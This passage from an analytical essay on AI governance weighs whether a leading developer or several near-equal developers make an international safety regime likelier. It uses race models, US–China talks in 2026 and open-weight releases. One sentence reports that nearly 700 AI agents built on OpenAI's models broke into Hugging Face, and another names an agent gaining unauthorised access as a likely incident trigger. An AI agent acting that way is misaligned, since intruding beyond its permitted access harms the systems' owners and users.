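Economists have studied the same refusal in ordinary product markets. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Stanley Besen and Joseph Farrell (1994) examine how two firms decide whether to share a technical standard. Firms of similar strength may fight to establish rival standards, or may both want a common standard but each prefer its own. Besen and Farrell call the case where one firm is dominant the "pesky little brother". The smaller firm wants compatibility because its customers would then benefit from the larger firm's network. The larger firm gains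 nothing by sharing and tries to prevent compatibility. It can assert patents or copyright over its interfaces, or change its technology so often that the smaller firm's products stop working with it.

This supports the condition, but only for compatibility standards, where the leader is protecting a network of users. With a safety standard, the leader stands to lose time instead. The tactic of constant change may still work, because a laboratory that replaces its models faster than outsiders can agree on how to test them avoids a common test without having to refuse one.

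The closest evidence about states comes from Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Krasner found that several possible arrangements in communications would have benefited everyone, and that states fought over which to choose. He rejects the assumption that states' main difficulty is finding such an arrangement. Power settled the choice by determining who could take part, by letting some states set rules such as who moved first, and by letting them change other states' payoffs through threats or links to other issues.

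In Krasner's cases, whether a regime formed depended on whether the strong states could act alone. States disagreed on basic principles for cross-border radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), and power was very unequal. No regime formed in either case because the stronger states could do as they liked. A regime did form for allocating radio frequencies. A weak state's transmitter can ruin a strong state's signal, so the strong states needed the weak ones to comply. Poorer countries later got some of what they asked for under that regime.

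A large lead blocks a regime where the leader can get what it wants alone, but much less where others can spoil the result. Both partly apply to AI. A leading country can train and deploy the best models without anybody's permission, as with remote sensing. But as with the radio spectrum, it cannot protect itself fully by acting alone, because a less careful developer abroad could release a model that helps criminals attack its hospitals. The more a leader fears harm from developers behind it, the lower its payoff without an agreement.

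### Leaders, laggards and the room for caution

The lead affects how carefully each side behaves in the meantime, as well as its willingness to join. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race between states for a powerful and risky technology. They assume that a state can improve its chance of being first by cutting corners on safety, but that this may cause a disaster that harms the loser as well as the winner. States that understand the danger may still accept it to keep a rival from winning, and their temptation to do so depends partly on whether they lead or trail.

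An example shows why, using illustrative figures that are not theirs. Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and a disaster is worth 0 to both developers. If a developer that hurried finishes first, there is a 20% chance of disaster. Hurrying raises a developer's chance of finishing first by up to 25 percentage points, but if both hurry, the effects cancel out.

Suppose first that the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both developers are careful. If the follower stayed careful, the leader would too, because being careful would be worth 9.6 to it and hurrying only 8. But the follower has little to lose, and hurrying is worth 3.8 to it, compared with 2.4 for being careful. Once the follower hurries, the leader's chance of winning falls to 70% and it does slightly better by hurrying as well (7.68 against 7.48), so both end up hurrying despite the leader's large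 initial advantage.

Suppose the leader is so far ahead that the follower's haste adds only 5 points to its chance. The leader can then ignore the follower and remain careful, which is worth 9.16. The table compares these outcomes with an enforceable agreement under which both are careful.

| State of the race | Without an agreement | Leader's gain from agreement | Follower's gain from agreement |
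|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Both hurry | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Leader ahead but within reach | Both hurry | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Leader almost out of reach | Only the follower hurries | 0.44 | −0.20 |

In this example, the leader gains most from common rules when it is ahead but still within reach, because the rules protect its position from a reckless challenger. If the leader is almost out of reach, it gains much less, and the follower prefers no agreement because it would almost certainly lose a careful race. A large lead can therefore make the follower refuse to cooperate, a possibility the usual statement of the condition omits. Different figures would move the boundaries between these cases, but the follower's temptation to gamble doesn't depend closely on them.

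The last row also contains the best argument for a large lead, which is that its holder has time to be careful. Anthropic has built this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

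Like other conditional pledges to pause, this policy is realistic about incentives. But it makes caution depend on the company's own judgment of how close its rivals are, and the company has incomplete knowledge of what they have built and a commercial reason to conclude that they are close. A unilateral pause also doesn't bind anyone else, so it provides a period of safety roughly as long as the lead, which can be useful for finishing tests or starting negotiations.

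### When the leader founds the regime

Scholars of international relations long held the stronger view that regimes depend on a dominant state. Charles Kindleberger (1973), in *The World in Depression*, blamed the severity of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Britain was willing but no longer able to do so, and the United States, which had the means, was not yet willing. Others developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state, or hegemon, creates and maintains international order, and that this order decays as the state declines.

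A leading state may benefit enough from a regime to pay for it alone. Suppose a regime costs 10 to run and brings benefits of 30. A state that receives 40% of the benefits gets 12, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody else contributes. If five equal states each receive 6, none will pay alone. In AI, a leading country might fund the testing bodies, publish its methods, and give others access to its market or its chips on condition that they comply. But this depends on the leader being willing. In Kindleberger's own example, the United States had the lead between the wars but declined the role.

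*The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Duncan Snidal, 1985) makes two objections to the theory. First, the theory treats the order a hegemon supplies as a public good, meaning that everyone benefits and nobody can be shut out. But a state strong enough to supply order alone is often strong enough to make others pay for it, or to shape it for its own advantage, so the smaller states may be worse off than before. Second, the theory assumes that several middling states cannot act together. In the example above, three of the five equal states could split the cost, and each would pay 3.33 and receive 6. Each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, but all three still gain by going ahead. Snidal concluded that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline and may even increase, because the other states can no longer leave the work to the hegemon.

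Both objections matter for AI. Safety is partly a public good, since everyone benefits when an accident is prevented, but a leader can withhold chips, models and access to its markets. A regime that relied on this could hold and still be plainly unfair. It would also be fragile, because members that joined under pressure would have a reason to leave once they could make their own chips. A leader's willingness to cooperate does not guarantee a regime either. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons when it offered the Baruch Plan for international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused it.

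### Whether the United States is such a leader

In 2026, American officials described the United States as ahead in AI and determined to stay there. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the country "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI, Semafor reported. In June he said the biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, but not at the price of "trillions of dollars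 of value".

A government that believes this values winning enormously and expects to win, so it expects to do well without an agreement. Bessent has nevertheless led the American side in talks with China. Asked on 20 November how the two fitted together, he said that an understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

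If AI resembles the radio spectrum, the danger from other countries' models should make a leader want common rules. Bessent concludes instead that the leader should protect itself by staying ahead. His account of the threat is also one-sided. Frudd quotes him as attributing any AI-based attack to Chinese models, but in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Staying ahead of China would not have prevented that attack.

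According to Voice of America, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He says this complicates any talks on cooperation, and he thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. On this view, the gap is too small for agreement, whereas the condition treats a large gap as the danger.

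The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because each side acts on its own estimate of its chances in the race. The earlier unequal bargain gave the leader 4 and the follower 2. Suppose the race without an agreement is worth 4 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 80%, it expects 3.2. A follower that agrees with that estimate expects 0.8 and needs a weight on the future of 0.71 to keep to the bargain. A follower that puts its own chance at 40% expects 1.6 and needs a weight of 0.88. In that case, the two sides together expect 4.8 from a race worth 4, and an offer that the leader considers generous looks poor to the follower.

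McGuire's argument implies a different remedy, because if he is right, China should become more willing to compromise as the gap widens. If a large lead is the obstacle, the United States should become more willing to compromise as the gap narrows. Chinese state media and commentators favour the second explanation. Asia Times (2026) reports that they attribute the American request for talks to fear that Beijing is gaining the upper hand, and that they expect further controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. This explanation is flattering to China, and they offer little direct evidence of American motives. The two sides plainly disagree about how large the gap is, and that is a question of measurement.

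Even if the American lead were much smaller, China would still object to outside inspection of model weights. Chatham House gives this objection as one of the reasons for the deadlock, and only a less intrusive method of checking would remove it. Chatham House adds that the prospect of an AI advantage no rival could match makes the race both highly desirable to win and dangerous to lose. It expects durable governance to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become more politically damaging than coordinating.

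The two countries may agree on more of the substance than this suggests. Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both and found potential common ground for dialogue. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation, work on shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. The 2026 talks have kept roughly to these topics.

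### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

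After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim suits a leader and a close follower equally well, because neither has to concede anything to the other. But the two countries agreed only to talk, and their first official exchange on AI under the Trump administration was still only planned in July, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

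Officials held those exchanges during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) records. Each government then published its own list of results on 26 September. The Chinese list, in the summary given by Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has three elements on AI:

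- a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits
- a further round of that dialogue in November
- a communication channel for AI-related incidents

The American fact sheet contains the same elements, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither account mentions a common standard, a shared test or any limit on development.

The lists also use different terms for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both sides had agreed to use its term, but the Chinese release refers throughout to artificial intelligence. This looks more like presidential branding than a dispute over substance, but terminology should be the easiest thing to standardise, so it is a small sign that agreeing on the rest may be harder.

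The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it would need its own standard to work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kinds of incident would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A shared threshold would be a documented specification that both sides follow, and complying would be fairly easy, since it requires a warning but no restraint. A government might still be reluctant to reveal a laboratory's embarrassment or vulnerability to its main rival.

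After the summit, on 23 October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Krasner's account would predict these positions, because a follower usually has more to gain from rules made in a body where every state has a voice, and a leader from rules made between the two of them or from no rules.

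Bessent came closest to the subject of testing in prepared remarks on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix used a Chinese word meaning norms or specifications for "best practices", in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). The difference matters because two laboratories can exchange descriptions of how they test without changing anything, whereas a specification gives each side something to hold the other to. Bessent's English text mentions only the exchange. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that his remarks also left open whether the incident channel was working yet.

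Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the official account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

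The next day Bessent disclosed the understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. The understanding extends the Lima affirmation from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but without a text, major operations and human involvement are undefined and neither side has anything to check. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent had raised the testing of advanced models before release, but neither his remarks on 20 November nor the published Chinese account reports any result on it.

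## Several developers of similar capability

The United States and China negotiate as two governments, but more than two companies build the AI systems they discuss. The condition that there be several capable developers combines three factors that can vary separately: how many developers there are, how close they are in capability, and how many states they answer to. Some arguments for the condition depend on only one of these. But the best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that having more developers, closer in capability, makes the race more dangerous.

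### Number, equality and nationality

Four hypothetical cases show how the three facts come apart.

| Case | Developers | Capability | States | Consequence for an international regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three level American laboratories, with no foreign rival near them | 3 | Equal | 1 | American law can bind all three, and other states have little to offer in exchange |
| One laboratory in each of two countries, level | 2 | Equal | 2 | Each state can trade restraint for restraint |
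| One laboratory in each of two countries, one far ahead | 2 | Unequal | 2 | The leader may prefer to have no agreement |
| Twenty level laboratories in eight countries | 20 | Equal | 8 | There are many parties to bind and to watch |

Parity helps only if it exists between the parties that make the bargain. If states make it, close competition among American laboratories is no substitute for a capable rival abroad, because the United States may still be far ahead of other countries. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore list the type of actor and the number of actors as separate variables.

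The stakes also depend on whether the developers are firms or governments. Firms in one country share a legislature and courts that can fine them, but no such authority governs states. A race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race*.

### Why parity might help

When three developers are equally capable, each has about a one in three chance of winning a race. Racing is therefore a poor alternative to an agreement, and each developer has a reason to accept restraint if the others do too. Equal capability matters more than the number of developers, since even with only two, each is as likely to lose as to win. The argument fails if developers overestimate their chances.

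Uncertainty about the future can also make developers prefer fair rules. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people who choose a long-lasting rule cannot predict what position they will occupy under it, so they have a selfish reason to choose one that treats every position tolerably. They called this the veil of uncertainty. In John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, people only imagine not knowing who they are, whereas this uncertainty is real. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), Oran Young applied the idea to states, which he thought could agree more easily when none could tell how a regime would affect it in the long run.

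Suppose three developers choose between two rules. A lopsided rule gives 7 to whichever of them leads and 1 to each of the others, while an even rule gives 4 to each. A developer that puts its chance of leading at p expects 1 + 6p from the lopsided rule, so it prefers the even rule if p is below 50%. Equally capable developers, each with a chance of about 33%, all prefer the even rule. So does a current leader that sees only a 40% chance of staying ahead while the rule lasts. Developers can therefore be unsure enough of their future position to prefer an even rule without being equally capable. Equal capability may also not be enough, since one developer may have just secured far more chips than the rest and so expect to lead. Frequent revision reduces the uncertainty too, because if developers expect to rewrite a standard every year, most can guess where they will stand when it applies.

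Rivals also have the skill to check one another. Few outsiders can tell whether a laboratory has tested a model properly, but a competitor that builds similar models can often repeat the test. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of safety tests they had run on the other's models. This requires only two developers, and their capabilities need not be exactly equal. However, rivals have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults, and a laboratory will be reluctant to show a competitor its unreleased models. A specialist evaluator with no products of its own could do the same work with fewer conflicts of interest, if it could hire people with the necessary skill.

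The last argument is that having several developers helps to show what a standard should require. If only one firm can build the most advanced systems, its internal procedures are the only basis for a rule, and nobody can easily tell which of them are necessary for safety and which merely describe how that firm makes its product. A second developer with a different design would help to show which are which. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires at least two independent, interoperating implementations before a specification can become a full Internet Standard.

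Developers that reach the same capability by the same methods would provide a weaker check, because their systems may share the same flaws. They may also be more likely to deploy too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to race to do so when their technologies are more closely correlated. In the same model, though, firms sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

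### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its project then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

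Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, the race depends mainly on skill, and when μ is low, a team can advance a lot by skimping on safety.

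The effect of equality is clearest when every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second. If the best team chooses safety s, the second can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

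The leader can therefore adopt a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to the maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows it to take every precaution. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that are exactly level take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that do not know even that. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

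| Enmity | Teams | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

These percentages are useful only for comparison, not as forecasts. In every column, the risk rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. It is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard.

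Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the largest risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, but rises to 17% with ten.

In the version of the model where all capabilities are known, adding teams increases the danger only because it tends to narrow the gap between the best team and the second. The leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is that gap, regardless of how many teams trail behind. With n teams, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows.

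### Luck, speed and shared resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team always wins the race, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. They add a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how reliably better performance wins. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

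If luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little, so both states are more careful. Less decisive races are therefore generally safer, even between equals. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and race less hard, or that they are close and abandon caution. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plotted example, making capabilities public, compared with each state knowing only its own, reduces the risk when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6. So the result that parity is dangerous and openness makes it worse holds only for races in which small advantages are decisive.

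The historical cases fit this pattern loosely. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States revived a delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a comparable race. These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because the Soviet and South African programmes differed in much more than secrecy.

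Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which either the winner's or the loser's system can cause a disaster. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but its safety depends partly on the other's. If both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted. The 55% figure assumes that the maximum safety level of 1 limits neither choice. The two-sided version of the race is closer to AI, where several developers may deploy dangerous systems at about the same time.

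*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and co-authors, models teams that choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe teams advance s times as fast and take a larger share of the market as they go, but regulators may catch them, and a setback may wipe out everything they have won.

In a simplified race, suppose that the final prize is far larger than any earlier earnings, that regulators catch nobody, and that unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, each team's return per unit of time is 1.5(1 − p) times what it would be if everyone were safe, where p is the chance of a setback. All the teams therefore do better if everyone is safe once p exceeds 33%. But a team that thinks every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely prefers safety only if p exceeds 78% in a two-team race, 88% with three teams and 94% with five. When p is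 between 33% and the higher threshold, the teams need an enforced rule to get the outcome they would all prefer, and this range widens as more teams join.

Inequality may sometimes help. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies the same game when some participants have many more connections than others, and finds less conflict between private incentives and safety than in a uniform population. However, those participants differ in influence rather than capability.

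*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms puts more of it into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model also gives a reason to expect support for common rules, since a firm that can credibly commit to going slower induces its rivals to slow down too.

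### Whether near-equals can restrain one another

These race models mostly describe what happens without an agreement, and show why parity is dangerous in that case. A regime would change the incentives, so whether evenly matched developers would keep to an agreed rule is a separate question.

The model of a race between n teams gives a rough condition for a safety agreement to hold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) states that a team's expected payoff before it knows its rank is the average level of safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. If equally capable teams all agree to full safety, each expects 1 − e(n − 1)/n. A team that secretly reduces its safety slightly wins almost certainly and gets about 1. Suppose this leads every team to race without precautions in every later round, which is worth 0. In the repeated game, the agreement then holds if each team puts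 a weight of at least e(n − 1)/n on the next round.

With an enmity of 1, teams must give the next round a weight of at least 0.5 to keep a rule if there are two of them, 0.8 if there are five and 0.9 if there are ten. With an enmity of 0.5, the required weights are only 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45. Teams of similar capability can therefore keep a rule, and five moderately hostile teams can do so more easily than two bitter rivals. The calculation assumes that each race is followed by another and that the other teams discover a breach before the next round. If the first race decides everything, the weight on the next round is close to 0 and the rule fails.

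The same payoffs illustrate the veil of uncertainty. A team with an enmity of 1 that does not know its rank gains from an agreement on full safety, because it might win. If it learns that it will lose, it has no reason to sign, because its payoff is 0 with or without the agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Let λ be the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. Fudenberg and Koh find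 three possibilities for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint from a tie at the threshold.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both be stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can be stable and an unconditional race cannot.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Under restraint, a leader close to the threshold slows down until its rival catches up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety does. Parity is therefore stable if the shared danger is great enough. Between the boundaries, its stability depends on what each developer expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This loss of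 about 1.5% is enough to keep both racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when a model is released, after a delay of L, a rival that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the firm responds. With g at 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of work at full speed. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside companies could shorten the delay.

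This is consistent with the information hazard because the two results concern different uses of information. A developer that knows a rival is close can see how much it could gain by cutting corners. But a regime depends on developers being able to respond to a breach, and for that they need to know how their rivals behave. It might therefore help for inspectors to report whether a laboratory followed the rules while keeping its capabilities confidential. Separating the two completely would be difficult, since reporting that a developer broke a limit on training also reveals something about its capability.

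In other models, the closest race is not always the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When technological pre-eminence is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too small, the laggard would presumably be giving up too good a chance of overtaking the leader.

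There is little direct evidence about behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round by roughly 1.8 to 1.9 in the fullest models. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move.

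The imitation result suggests that one developer's breach could spread. However, the experiment compares players who are ahead with players who are behind, so it does not show whether close races are worse than distant ones. Its setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, unlike the disasters in most of the models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used language models as the players, in groups of up to five, and found no consistent trend as groups got larger. Its results are exploratory too, and a language model in a game is a poor guide to how a company or government would behave.

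### When several becomes too many

Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member receives only part of the benefit from its own contribution, and that part shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a developer gives up one unit of value by practising restraint, which produces five units of benefit that all developers share equally. Each developer will practise restraint unprompted if there are four of them, because it gets back 1.25 units, but not if there are ten, because it gets back only 0.5. Small groups also notice more easily when a member fails to contribute. If every developer checks every other, three developers have three pairs to cover and ten have 45.

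Olson thought a small group was more likely to obtain a common benefit, especially if its members were unequal, because one member might gain enough to pay for the benefit alone. A leading state might pay for a regime for the same reason. His argument therefore suggests that a regime is more likely with few developers, but less likely if they are equal.

Full compliance also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer independently complies with a standard in a given year with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them comply that year is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 with three developers and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 with ten. Over five years, these probabilities fall to 0.46 and 0.08. For ten developers to be as likely to all comply as three, each would need an annual probability of about 0.985.

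Developers do not really act independently, since they respond to the same events and to one another. If they always complied or defected together, all would comply with probability 0.95, whatever their number. But one developer's breach could also lead the other nine to breach. The calculation assumes, too, that a single breach is enough to defeat the standard. If a regime of ten can tolerate one breach a year, its chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.91. Tolerating a breach is realistic when it is a late safety report, but much less so when it is the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

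The number of developers a regime can include depends on how reliably each one complies. If each developer independently has a 0.95 probability of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply falls below one half at 14 developers. If the probability is 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 developers. The limit is also higher where inspectors can detect breaches quickly, and lower where one breach can do irreversible harm.

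Governments can reduce the number of parties that have to negotiate. If ten developers are under the jurisdiction of two states, and each state can control its own companies, the agreement needs only two parties, though inspectors must still cover all ten laboratories. This advantage shrinks as capability spreads to more countries. Chatham House argues that the AI industry may become more multipolar and fragmented, making it harder for one or two actors to dominate.

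A more radical remedy is to replace the competing projects with a single international one. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think such a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. A single project would also remove the rivals whose skill and different designs make a common standard easier to check.

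### What open weights do to the count

Some developers publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a model, modify it and try to remove its safeguards. Publishing weights can greatly increase the number of people and organisations able to deploy or alter a capable model. It does not by itself create more developers able to train the most advanced systems, because training one requires large amounts of computing power, data and expertise.

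The number of parties that must comply depends on the standard. A rule about the largest training runs has to bind only a few developers, while a rule about how people use a published model has to bind everyone who has a copy. If 1,000 organisations hold the weights and each independently complies with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them comply is 0.37. For the most dangerous capabilities, a regime would have to apply its tests before release, since nobody can reliably recall the copies afterwards. Even then, one developer outside the rules could undo the others' restraint by publishing a comparable model.

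Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note that software is easy to copy, share and steal. They see a case for letting users access advanced AI only through an interface, without giving them the model, and for setting rules before the technology spreads. Theft can increase the number of actors who hold a model even if its developer never decides to publish it.

Open weights can also bring developers closer together in capability, because followers can study and build on a published model instead of repeating all the work behind it. They make checking easier too, since outsiders can test the model without its maker's permission. Openness may thus produce the similar capability that the condition requires while pushing the number of parties beyond what a regime can manage. This conflict is mild if published models are too weak to cause serious harm, but severe if they are only slightly behind the most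 capable systems and those systems are already dangerous.

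## How large the lead is and how many developers are close behind

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In August, ten companies were within a year of the most advanced public model, six of them American and four Chinese. Both figures depend on the method and cover only models that outsiders can test.

### What a lead in months measures

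The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals a little under a month of progress at that rate.

The gap between two models on a given day is different from the time a follower takes to reach a given level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by then, so the 3.4-month lag understates how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best model at the time.

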